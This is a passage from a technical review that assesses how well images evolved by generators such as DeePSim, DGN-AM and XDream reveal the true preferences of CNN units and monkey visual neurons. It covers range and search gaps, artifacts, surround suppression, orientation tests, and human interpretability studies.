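For several hidden CaffeNet units, an older method produced recognizable human or animal faces and DGN-AM did not. Ponce and colleagues found a code from which DGN-AM's generator, DeePSim, approximately reproduced a photograph of a monkey's face, so DGN-AM's search may have missed such codes. The older method also started from averages of real photographs, so some of its faces may come more from the starting image than from the unit's preference.

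This uncertainty also applies to the monkey experiments, where several recording arrays were in face-preferring regions. At one site there, Ge-15, the search repeatedly produced a black dot on a tan background. Ponce and colleagues compare the site to neurons that respond best to a single eye, in which case the image would show its real preference. But the search might produce the same image for a site that also responds to the rest of the face, if it failed to assemble a face. Adding the rest of the face around the dot would test this by showing whether the response rises.

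DGN-AM's images also looked worse for GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a network that recognizes human actions in video than for CaffeNet. The video network's design is a heavily modified version of CaffeNet's, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that either the design or the subject matter could explain its poor results. Their other results point towards the design. A network with nearly the same design as CaffeNet yielded good images even though it was trained on 2.5 million photographs of places, while GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet like CaffeNet, did not.

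An image made for an unfamiliar network may activate a unit strongly even if it looks poor and is hard to interpret. XDream's DeePSim images were super stimuli for most units in ResNet and Inception networks.

DeePSim also produces an artifact in some images, a patch with a characteristic shape at the centre right. Ponce and colleagues noticed it in several images, including ones evolved for CNN units. It appears in two of the three final images for the neuron Ri-10. That neuron was in the right hemisphere, which mainly processes the left half of the view, so it had little influence on the part of the image where the patch lay. The patch was easy to recognize as an artifact because it recurred for unrelated units. An artifact that appeared only alongside certain features would be much harder to distinguish from a preference.

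### Units built to prefer one image

Xiao and Kreiman built artificial units that each preferred one chosen picture, $t$, and then used XDream to look for it. A unit's activation depended on how closely an image $x$ matched the target:

$$f_t(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\,\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(t) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi$ gives either the image's pixel values or its features in CaffeNet's pool5 layer, and $n$ is the number of values. The target scores 0 and a poorer match scores below 0. An earlier version of the study used seven targets, including rendered shapes, a texture, a photograph and museum pieces.

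Fitting DeePSim codes directly to the seven targets produced approximate copies of all of them. Any detail missing from the best possible copy is a range gap. XDream, which received only the scores, then found images that broadly resembled the targets within 10,000 tries. Any further loss could be a search gap, but the scoring may also contribute, because pixel differences favour blurred images and pool5 features omit some information about position.

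The search therefore doesn't always drift towards the same few pictures that DeePSim can easily produce. But these units are unusually easy to search, because any small step towards the target raises the score. Selective late units give the search much less guidance, and the genetic algorithm fell far short of their best known activations. The seven targets also didn't include the fine static that a free-pixel search often finds, so they provide little evidence about preferences far outside DeePSim's range.

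CaffeNet's first layer offers a stricter comparison, because there the true pixel optimum is known exactly. Before its output is cut off at zero, each unit computes a weighted sum of 363 colour values:

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i .$$

If every pixel value must lie between 0 and 1, the best image has 1 wherever the weight is positive and 0 wherever it is negative. Ponce and colleagues evolved images for these units, and the images resembled the exact answers.

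The formula also shows that changing one value from its best setting to the opposite extreme lowers the sum by $|w_i|$, so an image can differ visibly from the pixel optimum at many pixels with tiny weights and lose almost no activation. Ponce and colleagues allowed for this by fading the pixels of the exact optimum that contributed least to the activation. Such a comparison is possible only in the first layer, where the patches are small and contain simple edges and colours that DeePSim can generate.

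### A model of surround suppression

Many visual neurons respond less when a pattern extends beyond their receptive field, an effect called surround suppression. An emptier surround may be one reason evolved images activate neurons more than photographs do, but only if the generator can leave part of the frame blank.

Xiao and Kreiman tested whether XDream's images show a unit's real preference, using units built from two features in AlexNet's first layer. A feature raised the activation when it appeared in a central disc and lowered it when it appeared in a ring around the disc. In XDream's images, the pattern appeared only in the centre, and it was larger when the disc was larger. Another unit preferred horizontal patterns in the centre and vertical ones around them, and XDream's images showed that arrangement too.

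DeePSim can thus leave an area empty or fill it, depending on the unit. An empty surround in one evolved image is still ambiguous. Patterns there may suppress the neuron, or the area may have no effect on the neuron and the generator happened to leave it plain. Repeating the evolution can help, because selection by score would not keep an area with no effect plain each time, although a bias in the generator might. Adding patterns to the surround and recording the response would be a more direct test.

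### Orientation preferences in V1

Ponce and colleagues also checked the method on real neurons whose preference they could measure separately. Experimenters have long used gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, to find the edge angle that a V1 neuron prefers. The researchers ran six evolutions at four V1 sites in one monkey, and one of those sites was a single neuron. They showed gratings at four angles and three stripe widths among the evolving images.

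They then took the centre of each evolved image, where the site's receptive field lay, and calculated how much of its detail ran at each angle. The resulting profile had a mean correlation of 0.59 with the site's responses to gratings, compared with 0.01 for shuffled data. The correlation was statistically significant in five of the six experiments.

A bias in DeePSim towards certain angles is unlikely to explain this match unless the sites happened to share that bias, though some overlap is possible with only four sites. The correlation accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the profile, but noise and the small number of grating angles probably lowered that figure. Orientation is also a simple feature that DeePSim produces easily, so this result doesn't show that the generator can produce everything an IT neuron prefers.

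The analysis also shows that only a small part of an evolved image may matter. The central patch measured 0.8 by 0.8 degrees of visual angle and the whole image 3 by 3 degrees, so the patch covered about 7% of the image. The surround can influence a V1 neuron, but much of what appeared there may have come from the generator or from chance. Someone who interpreted the whole image would probably see preferences that the site didn't have.

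### Predicting responses to photographs

If an evolved image shows what a neuron responds to in ordinary scenes, photographs that resemble it should activate the neuron more than photographs that don't. Ponce and colleagues tested this in the experiment described earlier, which compared evolved images with the ten photographs closest to them in AlexNet's fc6 features. They also showed the monkeys ten photographs from the middle of the similarity ranking and ten from the bottom.

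The closest photographs evoked the strongest responses of the three groups. From one group to the next, the response fell by a median of 5.7 to 21.1 spikes per second, depending on the monkey. The evolved images evoked stronger responses than any of the three groups.

This ranking is good evidence that the evolved images contain something relevant to the neurons' ordinary responses, because an image that activated a neuron only through a pattern absent from photographs would give little reason to expect it. But the prediction is coarse, since almost any picture with an animal's face might separate the best matches from the worst. For Ri-17, a neuron in PIT, the closest ImageNet photographs showed cats, dogs and monkeys, while the poorest matches showed places, rectilinear textures and objects with long straight edges. Ponce and colleagues didn't report the same test starting from each neuron's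 best photograph, so their result doesn't show whether the evolved image is a better guide.

The test could also overlook a preference that the evolved image doesn't show. Suppose a neuron responds to either of two unrelated features, like the earlier unit $\max(a, b)$, and the evolved image contains only $a$. Photographs with $b$ could then rank in the middle or near the bottom and still evoke strong responses, which a group average could hide. If one of ten photographs evoked 50 spikes per second and the other nine evoked 10, the average would be only 14. Looking for individual photographs that evoke stronger responses than predicted would be a better way to find preferred features missing from the evolved image.

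The evolved images may have drawn extra firing because they exaggerate a feature the photographs contain, but the photographs were not similar enough to them to establish this. Across all the evolution experiments, fc6 correlations between the evolved image and the 100 closest photographs ranged from 0.30 to 0.61, with a median of 0.36. Even a correlation of 0.61 leaves more than 60% of the variation in the features unshared. The photographs may have contained a weaker version of the preferred feature, the same feature with distracting surroundings, or only part of it. Editing a close photograph to strengthen one shared feature at a time would help distinguish these possibilities.

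Two tests described earlier give related but weaker evidence. In the first, some local features recur when different generators evolve images for the same site. In the second, images made on one encoding model often keep a good part of their predicted activation on another. Neither test uses new photographs or a case where the true preference is known.

### Position, size and rotation

IT neurons often keep their preferences when an object moves or changes size. A neuron that prefers a face to a cup usually still does when both are smaller. Ponce and colleagues found that the ranking of neurons' responses was more consistent across such changes for photographs than for evolved images. They tested three images of each kind in two monkeys, at three positions, three sizes and four rotations.

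They suggest that neurons tolerate such changes less when the image is close to optimal. That would fit a response with a narrow peak, where any change moves the image away from the best combination of features. The evolved image would then show what activates the neuron most but be misleading about what the neuron needs. The image's exact size and position could look essential even though the neuron responds well to photographs at many sizes and positions.

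The choice of images may also have produced much of the difference. The photographs were a close, a middle and a poor match to the evolved image, so their responses should have differed widely. The three evolved images came from a final generation and probably evoked similar responses. If the photographs evoked 40, 25 and 10 spikes per second and the evolved images 60, 58 and 56, a random change of a few spikes per second would often reorder the evolved images but rarely the photographs, even if moving or resizing affected both sets equally. It would be fairer to compare how far each response falls, or to choose evolved images from early, middle and late generations.

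The finding is therefore weak evidence that evolved images distort a neuron's preference, though it does support the narrower caution that a single image can miss part of a neuron's tuning. Xiao and Kreiman point out that the image that activates a neuron most strongly mixes the features the neuron is tuned to with details it tolerates and effects of context. For example, an image of an object at one size doesn't show whether the neuron would also respond to it at another.

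### Whether stronger images tell people more

Synthetic images often activate CNN units more than photographs do, but they don't seem to help people understand the units better than photographs do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people images that activated a channel strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it more. People were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs and 82% after seeing synthetic images (chance was 50%). Photographs had an advantage because the test images were also photographs, though researchers usually want to explain how units respond to photographs. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) gave people a harder task,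 judging which of two patches of an image could be hidden with less reduction in a unit's activation, and the gap nearly vanished. Accuracy was about 67% with synthetic images, 66% to 67% with photographs and other aids, and 60% with no examples. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used the original kind of task with a wider range of networks, and photographs were more helpful for every network they compared. Görgün and colleagues later found in a study of 58 people that their synthetic images, which match the feature statistics of photographs instead of maximizing activation, were easier to understand than other synthetic images.

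For each category in Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activity that photographs and synthetic images produced in every layer. On their scale, 1 means as similar as two photographs of the same category and 0 means as similar as photographs of different categories. The similarity was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third, so a synthetic image can activate the "cat" unit without activating the earlier layers as a photograph of a cat does. None of these synthetic images came from a generator such as DeePSim or BigGAN. The results show that higher activation doesn't guarantee a better explanation, but images from a generator might do better or worse. The nearest evidence is Tausani and colleagues' study, in which 25 people struggled to name the categories of DeePSim images made for a standard ResNet-50. Nobody seems to have repeated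 Borowski and colleagues' comparison or Geirhos and colleagues' layer test with such images, though both would be straightforward.
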